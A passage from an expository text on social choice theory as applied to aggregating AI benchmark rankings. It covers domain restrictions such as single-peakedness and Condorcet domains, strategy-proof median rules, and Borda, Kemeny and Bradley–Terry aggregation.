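The line runs from the most accurate and slowest model to the least accurate and fastest, so it has a natural interpretation for accuracy and speed. Its connection to answer length is less obvious, yet the majority order is exactly the length ranking, even though the average lengths differ by less than 0.03 bytes. Black's theorem guarantees that the majority verdicts are consistent with one another, but not that the metric in the median position measures anything important.

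### Even numbers and phantom evaluators

With an even number of evaluators, ties can break transitivity. Suppose two evaluators have the rankings C-A-B and B-C-A, which are both single-peaked on the line B, C, A. They disagree about A and B and about B and C, so both pairs tie. Transitivity would then require A to tie with C, but both evaluators rank C above A. The result is therefore not a ranking, although there is no majority cycle, since only one of the three comparisons has a winner.

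The same thing can happen with an odd number of evaluators if some of their rankings contain ties. For example, adding a third evaluator who ranks A, B and C equally doesn't change the result of any comparison, so the problem remains. This is why the theorem requires strict rankings.

An even number of evaluators can also leave several alternatives unbeaten. In another example from Elkind and colleagues, six evaluators judge five alternatives on the line a, b, c, d, e. Two have a as their favourite, one has b, two have d and one has e. The two middle favourites are b and d, and no majority ranks anything above b, d or the alternative between them, c, even though nobody ranks c first.

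The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a repair that uses a "phantom" evaluator. The organizers choose one more ranking that is single-peaked on the same line, add it to every profile, and take majorities as usual. The number of evaluators is now odd, so Black's theorem applies. The method still satisfies weak Pareto because a single phantom cannot outvote a unanimous group of two or more. It also satisfies independence because the phantom's ranking is the same in every profile.

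In the two-evaluator example, adding a phantom evaluator with the ranking C-B-A makes the collective ranking C-B-A, while adding one with the ranking B-C-A makes B the winner. The phantom can only break ties, because any majority among an even number of real evaluators leads by at least two votes. But the choice of its ranking gives some alternatives an advantage, so the rule no longer satisfies the equal treatment of alternatives that May's theorem requires.

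### Why nobody gains by misreporting

When the evaluators are people, they may report false rankings to get a result they like better. If evaluators can hold any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, only dictatorships prevent this kind of manipulation, by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. But if all the evaluators' rankings are single-peaked along the same fixed line, choosing the median evaluator's favourite prevents it too.

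Suppose seven people report their favourite tax rates and the fourth lowest becomes law. The person whose favourite wins has no reason to lie. Someone who wants a lower rate can't change the result by reporting an even lower one. If they report a rate above the winning one, the result either stays the same or moves further from their favourite. The same reasoning applies in reverse to people who want a higher rate.

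When a group uses the average, a person can gain by misreporting their preference. If three people want rates of 20, 30 and 70 percent, the average is 40, and the second person can bring it down to 30 by reporting zero. The median is 30, and the person who wants 70 percent can't raise it by reporting 100.

Other rules are also immune to misreporting, such as always choosing the lowest reported favourite. In 1980, the French economist Hervé Moulin identified all the immune rules among those that choose one winner, treat evaluators alike and never choose an alternative if everyone prefers another. As Elkind and colleagues state the theorem, such a rule for n evaluators is immune on a fixed line if and only if it chooses the median of 2n − 1 positions: the n reported favourites and n − 1 positions that the designers fix in advance. The fixed positions may coincide.

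The fixed positions are also called phantoms, though here each is only a favourite and not a whole ranking. If all the phantoms are at the left end of the line, the median is the leftmost real favourite. If n is odd and half the phantoms are at each end, the rule chooses the median of the real favourites. For quantities between 0 and 1, placing the phantoms at 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n gives a rule that approximates the average. With three evaluators whose favourites are 0, 0 and 1, the phantoms are at 1/3 and 2/3, and the median of the five numbers is 1/3, which is exactly the average of the three favourites.

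Rules of this kind also prevent groups from gaining by coordinating false reports, and each evaluator has to report only a favourite. But the guarantee holds only if the evaluators' real preferences are single-peaked on the agreed line. Someone who wants a tax rate of either zero or 70 percent, and dislikes everything in between, may gain by lying.

### What the restriction gives up

On a fixed line of m alternatives, only 2^(m−1) of the m! strict rankings are single-peaked. The alternative an evaluator ranks last must be at one end of the line, so there are two choices for last place. Once that alternative is removed, there are again two choices for the next place up, and so on until only the favourite is left. The single-peaked rankings number 4 of 6 with three alternatives, 16 of 120 with five, and 512 of 3,628,800 with ten.

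The restriction excludes fewer profiles if the line is not fixed in advance, because a profile can then be single-peaked on any line. Three strict rankings of three alternatives fail to be single-peaked exactly when each alternative comes last once. There are six ways to assign the last places and two ways to complete each ranking, which makes 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 of the 216 profiles. The other 168, or about 78 percent, are single-peaked. The share falls quickly as the rankings get longer. For three random rankings, Gordienko and colleagues put it at about 11 percent with five models and about 0.004 percent with nine models.

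Only 12 of those 48 profiles have a majority cycle, so the condition excludes 36 profiles for which majority rule would work. Weaker conditions, such as value restriction, exclude fewer of these. The case for single-peakedness is that people can often tell from the nature of a decision, before they see any rankings, whether the condition is likely to hold.

### How to test for a line

If nobody knows the right line in advance, one way to find out whether it exists is to try every order of the alternatives, as Gordienko and colleagues do. Their largest sets have nine models, which gives 181,440 possible lines, since a line read backwards is the same line. With 20 models there would be more than 10^18.

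Elkind and colleagues describe a much faster method, whose running time is proportional to the number of evaluators times the number of alternatives. It builds the line from the outside in. At each step, it finds every alternative that some evaluator ranks last among those remaining. If there are three or more, no line exists, because one of them would lie between two others and create a dip. If there are one or two, they go in the outermost free places, and the alternatives already on the line help determine which side each one goes on.

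Three evaluators rank five alternatives e-d-b-c-a, e-d-c-b-a and d-e-c-a-b. Each ranking puts either a or b last, so these two go at the ends of the line. Of the remaining three, c is last in every ranking. It must go next to a, because next to b it would lie between e and b, and the first evaluator ranks it below both. Alternatives d and e can fill the last two places in either order, so the rankings are single-peaked on both a-c-d-e-b and a-c-e-d-b.

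When the method fails, the profile always contains one of two patterns. In the first, three evaluators rank the same three alternatives, and each puts a different one last. The second involves two evaluators and four alternatives. One evaluator ranks a and d above b, and b above c, while the other ranks c and d above b, and b above a. Then a and c must be at the ends of the line, and d must be next to both, which leaves no place for b.

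For a single profile, though, it is simpler to check the majority relation for cycles directly, and some profiles have no cycles even though no line fits them. A line is more useful for predicting that future profiles will have no cycles. That requires a reason to expect later rankings to fit the line, such as a shared concern with cost; a fit with the rankings already collected is not enough. Some political theorists argue that discussion can create this kind of structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2013 study by List and colleagues as evidence that it sometimes does.

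### A second dimension

Black's result does not carry over when evaluators care about two things. Suppose three councillors have to set the budgets for schools and roads, in millions. Their ideal budgets, with schools first, are (2, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 3), and each ranks proposals by straight-line distance from their ideal. The proposals are x = (1, 1), y = (5, 1) and z = (3, 4).

| Councillor's ideal | Distance to x | Distance to y | Distance to z | Ranking |
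|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 | x, y, z |
| (4, 2) | 3.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | y, z, x |
| (2, 3) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | z, x, y |

This is Condorcet's cycle again. As on a line, each councillor has one ideal and likes proposals less the further they are from it, but here that does not prevent a cycle.

Taking the median on each budget separately doesn't solve the problem. The median ideal is 2 million for schools and 2 million for roads, but the first two councillors both prefer (2.5, 1.5) to (2, 2), because it is closer to each councillor's ideal. So the council would vote to replace (2, 2).

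The difficulty isn't specific to straight-line distance. Elkind and colleagues also define a version of single-peakedness that uses several lines. It requires only that an alternative never rank below two others if it lies between those same two on every line. With two lines, this condition excludes no profile if there are four or fewer alternatives. For example, if the lines are a, b, c, d and b, d, a, c, no alternative lies between the same two others on both, so the condition never applies. With three lines, the same is possible for up to 16 alternatives.

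Majority voting over points on a plane still has a stable winner in some special cases. Suppose five evaluators have their ideal points at the centre and four corners of a square. The centre beats every other point, because the evaluator at the centre and at least one from each pair of opposite corners vote for it. But if one corner ideal moves even slightly off its diagonal, some point near the centre beats the centre by three votes to two.

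Without such a balance there is generally no unbeaten point. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved a stronger result for evaluators who rank points by their distance from an ideal point. If no point is a median in every direction, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other, including points far from everyone's ideal. Norman Schofield extended this to a wider class of preferences in 1978. In principle, whoever sets the order of the votes could bring about almost any outcome, even if every evaluator votes sincerely.

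## Other restrictions on rankings, and how far they reach

Other structures besides a line also prevent majority cycles. In 1966 the economist Amartya Sen found a more general condition that applies to three alternatives at a time. Other economists found that cycles can also be avoided if the alternatives fall into groups, or if the evaluators themselves can be arranged in a line. These conditions all concern majority rule. In 1977 Ehud Kalai and Eitan Muller described the domains on which at least one rule of any kind can meet Arrow's other conditions.

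### Value restriction

A profile of strict rankings is value-restricted if, among every three alternatives, there is one that never comes first, or never comes second, or never comes third. The alternative and the position can differ from one triple to the next.

Sen proved that the majority relation of such a profile is a ranking if the number of evaluators is odd. If it were not, some three alternatives would form a cycle, since there are no ties, with majorities for x over y, y over z and z over x. Any two majorities share at least one evaluator, so someone prefers x to y and y to z, and therefore holds the ranking x-y-z. In the same way, someone holds y-z-x and someone holds z-x-y. Each alternative comes first once, second once and third once in these three rankings, so the profile isn't value-restricted.

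Single-peaked profiles are a special case, because no one ranks the middle one of any three alternatives on the line last. Profiles with the opposite shape also qualify. If a town must put a polluting factory somewhere along a road and every resident wants it far from home, no resident ranks the middle one of any three sites first.

Value restriction also covers profiles that no line fits. Elkind and colleagues give the example of two evaluators who rank four alternatives a-b-c-d and d-b-c-a. With only two evaluators, at least one of any three alternatives is never ranked last among the three, so the profile is value-restricted. On a line, a and d would have to be at the ends, since each comes last once. Then c would lie between b and one of the ends, and the evaluator who ranks that end first ranks c below both b and that end.

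A profile violates the condition only if three evaluators rank some three alternatives in Condorcet's pattern. The six strict rankings of x, y and z form two families: x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, and their reverses z-y-x, x-z-y and y-x-z. Any two rankings from different families put exactly one alternative in the same position, and no other ranking puts it there. So if a profile is missing at least one ranking from each family, some alternative never takes some position. For example, if nobody holds x-y-z or x-z-y, then x never comes first.

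With exactly three evaluators, value restriction therefore excludes only the profiles that have a majority cycle. For three alternatives it admits 204 of the 216 profiles, while 168 are single-peaked. With more evaluators it also excludes some profiles that have no cycle. For example, if three evaluators hold x-y-z, one holds y-z-x and one holds z-x-y, the profile contains Condorcet's pattern, but the majority order is x-y-z. With only one evaluator for each ranking, there would be a cycle. Value restriction rules out cycles however many evaluators hold each ranking, so it still rules them out if organizers later change the evaluators' weights.

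### Groups of alternatives

The Japanese economist Ken-ichi Inada introduced group separability in 1964. A profile is group-separable if every set of two or more alternatives splits into two groups such that each evaluator ranks one whole group above the other. The evaluators may disagree about which group is better. Here is a small example, adapted from one by Elkind and colleagues, in which three people rank cities by continent first and then by country:

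| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Ana | Austin, Calgary, Madrid, Lisbon |
| Ben | Calgary, Austin, Lisbon, Madrid |
| Cleo | Lisbon, Madrid, Austin, Calgary |

Majority voting here amounts to three separate choices between two options. North America beats Europe, Austin beats Calgary and Lisbon beats Madrid, each by two votes to one. The majority order is Austin, Calgary, Lisbon, Madrid, which none of the three people holds. No arrangement of the cities on a line makes all three rankings single-peaked, because among Calgary, Madrid and Lisbon, each city comes last in one person's ranking.

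Group-separable profiles are value-restricted because splitting any three alternatives leaves one of them alone, and that one never comes between the other two.

Gordienko and colleagues expect this structure in benchmarks where some models do worse than the rest on every metric, since the weak models then form a group. But the condition also has to hold among the stronger models. If the Formal Logic example had a fourth model that came last on all three metrics, that model would split off, but the cycle among the other three would remain. In the Human Aging example, GPT-4-1106-Preview comes either first or last on every metric, so it can form a group by itself, and the profile is both group-separable and single-peaked.

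### Evaluators in a line

A profile is single-crossing if the evaluators can be lined up so that, for every pair of alternatives x and y, those who rank x above y are all at one end and those who rank y above x are all at the other. Voters' preferences over income tax rates are a standard example. If one voter prefers a higher rate to a lower one, everyone with a lower income probably does too, since they gain more from redistribution. Profiles are also single-crossing when people score models by a weighted sum of accuracy and speed and differ only in the weight they give to speed. As that weight rises, the gap between two models' scores changes at a constant rate, so it can change sign only once.

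With an odd number of evaluators, the majority relation is the ranking of the evaluator in the middle. If that evaluator ranks x above y, so does everyone on at least one side, and together they are a majority. The economist Paul Rothstein published this result in 1991. It may not hold for single-peaked profiles, as in the earlier example where the majority order matched nobody's ranking.

Single-crossing profiles are also value-restricted. Any three of the evaluators form a smaller single-crossing profile, whose majority relation is the middle evaluator's ranking, so they cannot hold Condorcet's three rankings, which produce a majority cycle. But a single-crossing profile need not be single-peaked. The rankings x-y-z, z-x-y and z-y-x are single-crossing in that order, but each alternative comes last once, which cannot happen in a single-peaked profile.

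### A condition close to unanimity

Gordienko and colleagues propose another condition for metrics that measure nearly the same thing, such as several versions of accuracy that differ only in how much extra text an answer may contain. A profile is "distance-restricted to degree 1" if no two evaluators order more than one pair of alternatives differently. Majority voting on such a profile never produces a cycle, whether the number of evaluators is odd or even.

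The condition is restrictive, because a profile that meets it contains at most two different rankings. Suppose it contained three, P, Q and R. Any two of them would differ on exactly one pair, so changing P into Q, Q into R and R back into P would take three flips, each reversing one pair. But these changes return every pair to its original order, so each pair flips an even number of times. The total must then be even, which contradicts the count of three.

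All the evaluators therefore agree on everything except, at most, the order of two neighbouring alternatives. With 15 models, they must be unanimous on at least 104 of the 105 pairs, which leaves at most one pair for majority voting to settle. Even with three evaluators and three alternatives, only 42 of the 216 possible profiles meet this restriction.

The condition can't be relaxed to allow two disagreements, because any two of Condorcet's three rankings disagree on exactly two pairs, and the three together produce a cycle.

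### How many rankings can be safe

The conditions so far apply to whole profiles. Someone who has to choose a rule before seeing any rankings may instead want to restrict which rankings each evaluator can hold, regardless of what the others choose. One such restriction is a Condorcet domain, a set of strict rankings from which an odd number of evaluators can each hold any ranking without creating a majority cycle.

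These sets are exactly the ones that satisfy value restriction. Sen's theorem shows that value restriction is enough, and Sen and Prasanta Pattanaik showed in 1969 that it is also necessary. A set that violates it contains Condorcet's pattern for some x, y and z. With 2s + 3 evaluators, suppose s + 1 hold x-y-z, s + 1 hold y-z-x and one holds z-x-y. Each comparison in the cycle then has at least s + 2 supporters, which is a majority.

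A Condorcet domain can include at most four of the six orders of any triple. For m alternatives, the set of single-peaked rankings on a fixed line has 2^(m−1) members. Johnson conjectured in 1978 that no Condorcet domain was larger (*An orderly algorithm for generation of Condorcet Domains*, 2025), but this is false even for four alternatives.

Peter Fishburn's alternating scheme produces larger sets of rankings. The alternatives are numbered along a line, and a rule applies to the middle-numbered alternative in each triple. If its number is odd, it must never rank last of the three, as in a single-peaked ranking, and if its number is even, it must never rank first. With four alternatives, nine rankings satisfy these rules: 1234, 1324, 1342, 3124, 3142, 3412, 4312, 3421 and 4321.

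| Alternatives | All strict rankings | Largest Condorcet domain | Single-peaked on a fixed line | Most in a single-crossing profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 | 16 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 100 | 64 | 22 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 224 | 128 | 29 |

The alternating scheme gives the largest possible set for four to seven alternatives. For eight it gives 222 rankings, but *The Largest Condorcet Domain on 8 Alternatives* (Leedham-Green, Markström and Riis, 2023) presents a set of 224 and proves, using a supercomputer search, that none is larger. Eight alternatives form 56 triples with six possible restrictions for each, which gives 6^56 combinations, a number with 44 digits. The search avoided checking most of them by abandoning any branch that could lead only to a duplicate or to a set contained in a larger one. The set of 224 is unique apart from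 relabelling. Unlike the alternating scheme's set, it never contains both a ranking and its reverse.

For larger numbers of alternatives, Fishburn also devised a replacement scheme. It replaces one alternative in a Condorcet domain with a block of new ones, which stay together in every ranking and are ordered according to a Condorcet domain of their own. The size of the resulting domain is the product of the sizes of the original two, and from 16 alternatives at the latest it can be larger than the domain the alternating scheme produces. Using the replacement scheme, *Improved lower bounds for the maximum size of Condorcet domains* (2026) shows that the largest domains grow at least as fast as about 2.198^n, where n is the number of alternatives. Raz had earlier proved that they grow no faster than c^n for some constant c. The number of all rankings, n!, eventually outgrows any such power,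 so the share of rankings that a Condorcet domain can contain shrinks towards zero, and it is already below 0.6 percent with eight alternatives.

For any number of alternatives from four upwards, some Condorcet domains contain just four rankings, and adding any fifth would make a cycle possible. *Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) cites this as a 1981 result by Raynaud.

### When any rule at all can work

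Another rule may still work on a set of rankings where majority rule fails. Condorcet's three rankings are an example. Suppose each of two evaluators may hold only x-y-z, y-z-x or z-x-y. By default, let the result put x above z, y above x and z above y, but reverse any pair that both evaluators rank the other way. If they hold x-y-z and y-z-x, both rank y above z, so the result is y-x-z. The other combinations also produce rankings. This rule satisfies weak Pareto and independence, and neither evaluator is a dictator.

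Kalai and Muller (1977) determined exactly which sets of rankings permit such a rule. In their framework, all evaluators choose from the same set of strict rankings, and the combined ranking must also be strict. They first proved that, for any number of evaluators greater than two, a non-dictatorial rule exists if and only if one exists for two evaluators.

For two evaluators, consider the pairs on which one of them is decisive. Call this collection R, and write "x over y" for an ordered pair. A pair is contested if some allowed ranking puts x above y and another puts y above x. Uncontested pairs belong to R in both orders, since nobody can ever dispute them. If R contained no contested pair, the other evaluator would be a dictator, and if it contained all of them, this one would be. A non-dictatorial rule exists exactly when some collection between these extremes satisfies the following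 conditions for all x, y and z, wherever x is contested with both y and z:

| If the allowed rankings include the orders | and R contains | then R must contain |
|---|---|---|
| x-y-z and y-z-x | x over y | x over z |
| x-y-z and y-z-x | z over x | y over x |
| x-y-z | x over y, and y over z | x over z |
| x-y-z | z over x | y over x, or z over y |

The top row follows from a version of the step in Arrow's proof that extends decisiveness from one pair to another. It uses a profile in which the decisive evaluator ranks the options x-y-z and the other ranks them y-z-x. The other rows follow from similar arguments.

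For single-peaked rankings, R can consist of every pair in which the alternative on the left comes first. The rule then puts the left alternative above the right one unless both evaluators rank the right one higher. This is the same as majority voting among the two evaluators and a phantom evaluator who ranks everything from left to right.

If every triple can occur in all six orders, the conditions spread decisiveness from any contested pair to every other, so only dictatorships remain. This happens under universal domain, but it can also happen under a severe restriction. With four alternatives, suppose that evaluators may hold only these six of the 24 strict rankings:

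d-a-b-c, a-c-b-d, b-a-d-c, b-c-d-a, c-a-d-b, d-c-b-a

For any three of the four alternatives, all six orders appear somewhere in this list. With three evaluators, the restriction excludes more than 98 percent of the profiles of strict rankings, yet every rule that meets the remaining conditions is a dictatorship. Whether a restriction helps depends on which rankings it excludes rather than how many. Fishburn's set for four alternatives allows nine rankings, three more than this list, and majority rule works on it.

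A restriction can also be too narrow to avoid dictatorship. If it allows only one ranking, all evaluators share that ranking, weak Pareto forces the combined ranking to match it, and every evaluator counts as a dictator.

A rule can have no dictator and still ignore some evaluators. Kalai and Muller, for example, extend a two-evaluator rule to a larger group by ignoring everyone but the first two members. Blair and Muller, in *Essential aggregation procedures on restricted domains of preferences*, therefore identify the domains that permit rules under which every evaluator has some power. Busetto, Codognato and Tonin, in *Nondictatorial Arrovian Social Welfare Functions*, extend Kalai and Muller's original result to rules that can produce ties.

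### A whole domain, not one profile

Independence and the absence of a dictator are properties of a rule over its whole domain. Independence is a condition on pairs of profiles, so a rule cannot violate it on a single one. If the domain contains only one profile, anyone whose ranking matches the result is a dictator by definition. Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1986 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) that this need not be a problem, because the person may just be on the winning side of every issue. On Human Aging, for example, the majority order matches the ranking by answer length, so answer length would be a dictator if that were the only profile in the domain.

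The same profile can belong to one domain with a dictator and another without one. Suppose that in every admissible profile, at least two of three committee members hold the same strict ranking. Majority voting then always produces the shared ranking. If any two members can agree while the third disagrees, nobody is a dictator. But if one of the two who agree is always Zelig, the conformist from the earlier example, the same rule makes him a dictator.

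Majority rule can have a dictator on single-crossing profiles for a similar reason. If the evaluators' order is fixed, for instance by income, the majority ranking always matches the ranking of the person with the median income. That person is a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though every vote counts equally.

The theorems in Gordienko and colleagues state that if the rankings on one dataset are single-peaked, group-separable or distance-restricted to degree 1, the majority relation satisfies independence and has no dictator. But the proofs show that no metric is a dictator by using other profiles with the same structure, in which the remaining metrics outvote it. The theorems therefore hold for a domain that includes those profiles. If the rankings on one dataset have such a structure, the majority verdicts there form a ranking, at least when the number of metrics is odd. Whether some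 metric is a dictator depends on which other profiles are in the domain.

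## The case for giving up independence

Restricting the domain helps only when the rankings have a suitable structure. A rule that ranks three or more alternatives for every possible profile and has no dictator must violate either weak Pareto or independence. Hardly anyone wants a rule that puts y above x when every evaluator ranks x above y, so people who keep the universal domain usually give up independence. Borda's count violates independence but meets Arrow's other four conditions. Its defenders don't consider this a great loss, because they think independence bars the use of relevant information.

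### What position can reveal

Maskin (2024), in *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, considers an electorate in which 45 percent rank x-z-y and 55 percent rank y-x-z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, every hundred voters give x 245 points, y 210 and z 145. If the first group moves z to the bottom, making its ranking x-y-z, y leads x by 255 points to 245. Nobody has changed their order of x and y, so independence requires the collective order of x and y to stay the same.

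Maskin argues that the order of x and y should be free to change, because voters who rank z between x and y probably care more about the difference between them. Imagine an observer who knows nothing about the alternatives and thinks each of a voter's three levels of satisfaction is equally likely to belong to x, y or z. If the voter ranks z between x and y, the gap between x and y runs from the voter's highest level to the lowest. Otherwise it is only part of that distance. If each level is a random number between 0 and 1, the gap averages one half in the first case and one quarter in the second.

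The inference depends on the observer not knowing how the alternatives are related. Suppose z is a slightly worse copy of x. Most people who prefer x to y will rank x-z-y, even if their preference is weak. Maskin replies that people choose a rule before they know which alternatives will come up, so they have no reason then to treat the alternatives differently. This answer works well for a constitution, but less well where people who know the rule can add their own alternatives.

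Gerry Mackie objected in 2003 that "irrelevant" has two meanings in this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the 2000 American presidential election. Whether voters preferred Gore to Bush should not depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, who wasn't running. But independence also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and relevant in the ordinary sense.

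The economist Marc Fleurbaey gave a different reason, based on fairness. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. This distribution is envy-free if neither would rather have the other's basket. To check this, we need to know how each of them ranks it against the same distribution with the baskets swapped. In a second distribution, Bob has given Ann an apple and an orange. Both people always want more fruit, so Ann prefers the second distribution and Bob the first. Depending on how they value apples against oranges, only the first distribution may be envy-free, or only the second. A rule that favours envy-free distributions must order the two differently in these cases, which independence forbids because neither person's ranking of the pair has changed. Fleurbaey recommends a weaker condition, under which the order of two options may also depend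 on which other options each person finds exactly as good as one of them.

### Arrow's defence and the problem of spoilers

In 1963 Arrow defended independence by arguing that a group can observe preferences among available alternatives but not preferences that involve unavailable ones. This is a reason to ignore opinions about Lincoln, but preferences about Nader were as observable as any others. Independence requires a group to ignore other alternatives when it compares two, even if all of them are available. A benchmark's organizers have results for every listed system, so observability gives them no reason to ignore a third system when they compare two.

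A better argument is that independence prevents spoilers. In another of Maskin's examples, 40 percent of voters rank Trump above Kasich above Rubio, 25 percent rank Rubio above Kasich above Trump, and 35 percent rank Kasich above Trump above Rubio. If only first places count, Trump wins with 40 percent, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If the second group moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win. Independence excludes any rule that allows this.

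Maskin shows that a weaker condition also excludes it. Under his modified independence, the collective order of x and y may depend only on how each evaluator orders them and how many alternatives each evaluator ranks between them. Whether the second group ranks Rubio first or last, he is not between Kasich and Trump, so moving him cannot change their collective order.

Young's *Optimal Group Decisions* (1994) gives two practical reasons for wanting independence. Independence prevents people from changing the result by adding alternatives, and it lets a group decide among a few options without considering every possible one. Strictly, both are reasons for stability under added alternatives, but a family of rules that is always stable also satisfies independence. Maskin's weaker condition doesn't provide this protection, as an example with AI models shows.

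### Borda's count and mean win rate

When there are no ties, Borda's count and mean win rate both order the alternatives by how many pairwise comparisons each wins across all the rankings. The following example from Zhang and Hardt ranks three models on each of nine tasks, then adds a fourth model.

| Number of tasks | Ranking of three models | Ranking after model 4 joins |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
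| Three | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| Two | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

With three models, model 1 wins two comparisons on each of the first four tasks, none on the next three and one on each of the last two, for a total of 8 + 0 + 2 = 10. Model 2 wins 4 + 6 + 0 = 10 and model 3 wins 0 + 3 + 4 = 7. Zhang and Hardt divide each total by the number of tasks times the number of models, which is 9 × 3 = 27, so models 1 and 2 tie at 10/27 and model 3 has 7/27.

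The first three models keep the same order on every task when model 4 is added. But model 2 beats model 4 on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 now leads model 1 by 19/36 to 16/36. (The second version of the paper prints 17/36 for model 1, but the count gives 16/36.) Model 4 has 10/36 and model 3 has 9/36.

The example also works for a fixed list of four models. If model 4 came last on every task, models 1 and 2 would tie at 19/36. Moving model 4 up to its places in the table breaks the tie, which violates Arrow's independence. This change is consistent with Maskin's modified condition, because model 4 now ranks between models 2 and 1 on three tasks.

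A defender of the Borda count can say that model 1 does very badly on those three tasks, and that its losses to model 4 are further evidence of this. A critic can point out that model 1 beats model 2 on six of the nine tasks, and that model 2 took the lead only because someone submitted a model that no one would choose to use.

Condorcet made much the same criticism of Borda. In his example, 81 voters rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter comes first on 31 ballots and second on 39, Paul comes first on 39 and second on 31, and each comes last on 11. Borda's count puts Paul ahead by 109 points to 101. Yet 41 of the 81 voters prefer Peter to Paul, and 60 prefer Peter to Jack, so Peter is the Condorcet winner. Changing the points doesn't help, because Paul has eight more first places and eight fewer second places, so he leads whenever first place earns more than second. Condorcet explained that the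 method uses votes comparing Peter or Paul with Jack to judge Peter against Paul, and so relies on "irrelevant factors". Young calls this a clear forerunner of Arrow's condition.

Maskin derives Borda's equal steps between places from modified independence. Suppose equal thirds of the evaluators rank x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y. A rule that treats evaluators alike and alternatives alike must declare a three-way tie, because if it ranked x above y, it would also have to rank y above z and z above x, which is impossible. Two thirds of the evaluators rank x one place above y, and one third rank y two places above x. For x and y to tie, a two-place lead must therefore count twice as much as a one-place lead, as it does in Borda's count.

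His full theorem covers a continuum of evaluators with strict rankings. In that setting, Borda's count is the only rule that handles every profile, treats all evaluators equally and all alternatives equally, responds to changed rankings in the right direction, and satisfies modified independence and two milder conditions. The first is that tiny changes in group sizes cannot reverse a strict collective preference. The second is that if separate groups all arrive at the same strict ranking, the top alternative in that ranking also comes first when the groups merge.

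Arrow excluded strength of preference because he saw no sense in adding one person's satisfaction to another's. Borda's count adds positions, which anyone can observe, but it still lets one evaluator's two-place preference cancel two evaluators' opposite one-place preferences. The theorem doesn't show that a two-place lead means the same on one evaluator's list as on another's.

### Kemeny's rule

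John Kemeny proposed a rule in 1959 that follows majority comparisons as far as possible. The distance between two rankings is the number of pairs that they order differently, and Kemeny's rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance from the evaluators' rankings. Equivalently, it selects the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes.

Young applies the rule to an example from Condorcet with 60 voters. Of these, 33 prefer a to b and 42 prefer b to c, but only 25 prefer a to c, so there is a majority cycle. The ranking a-b-c has the support of the 33 votes for a over b, the 42 for b over c and the 25 for a over c, which makes 100. The others follow in the same way:

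| Ranking | Support |
|---|---|
| b, c, a | 104 |
| a, b, c | 100 |
| b, a, c | 94 |
| c, a, b | 86 |
| c, b, a | 80 |
| a, c, b | 76 |

Kemeny's rule therefore selects b-c-a. With three alternatives in a majority cycle, it always overrules the smallest majority, here the one for a over b. Borda's count gives b 69 points, a 58 and c 53, so it selects b-a-c.

Young also justifies the rule as a way to estimate a correct ranking. Suppose such a ranking exists, perhaps of three policies by how much crime they prevent per dollar, and each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, above one half. If the judgments are independent, the probability of the observed votes, given a correct ranking with support s, is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^(180 − s). This is largest for the ranking with the most support. As Young concedes, the independence assumption is unrealistic, and it even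 allows a single voter's judgments to form a cycle. When voters disagree about values and there is no correct ranking, Young still favours Kemeny's rule as a compromise, because it finds a kind of median of their rankings.

Kemeny's rule violates independence too. In the example, it ranks b above a, but it would rank a first if every voter moved c to the bottom. The rule satisfies a weaker condition that Young calls local independence. If some alternatives are next to each other in the result, deleting all the others leaves their order unchanged. Otherwise, reordering those alternatives could increase the ranking's support without affecting any other comparison. In the example, deleting a leaves b above c, and deleting b leaves c above a. Deleting c reverses a and b, which the condition allows because c was between them.

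Local independence means that nobody can reorder the leading alternatives by adding ones that finish below them all. Borda's count lacks this property. In another of Young's examples, it ranks three alternatives b-a-c on their own and c-a-b when three weaker ones are added, while Kemeny's rule ranks them a-b-c both times.

Young concludes from a theorem he published with Levenglick in 1978 that Kemeny's rule is the only one that treats evaluators alike, treats alternatives alike, respects unanimity, and satisfies local independence and reinforcement. Reinforcement requires that if two groups separately reach the same ranking, they also reach it when they vote together. Borda's count has all of these properties except local independence.

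Kemeny's rule has practical drawbacks. Several rankings can tie for the most support, as happens on the Formal Logic subject of MMLU, where three rankings each agree with five of the nine pairwise votes. The organizers then need a way to break the tie. Also, when there are many alternatives, no known method finds the best ranking quickly in every case. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) leaves the rule out of its collection of methods for this reason.

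### The Bradley–Terry model

On an arena leaderboard, users compare two anonymous responses at a time and never rank all the systems. The usual way to turn their votes into a ranking is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

probability that i beats j = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A system three times as strong as its opponent should therefore win three out of four comparisons. The organizers choose the strengths that make the observed votes most probable and sort the systems by strength.

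At the best fit, each system's actual number of wins equals the number the model predicts:

wins of i = sum over opponents j of n_ij × π_i / (π_i + π_j),

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. If every pair has met equally often, a stronger system has more predicted wins and so more actual wins. Sorting by strength is then the same as sorting by wins, which is Borda's count. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the result for equal numbers of comparisons and warns that it may fail otherwise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a version for unlimited votes on pairs chosen uniformly at random. In their version the voters can disagree in any way, so the votes need not fit the model.

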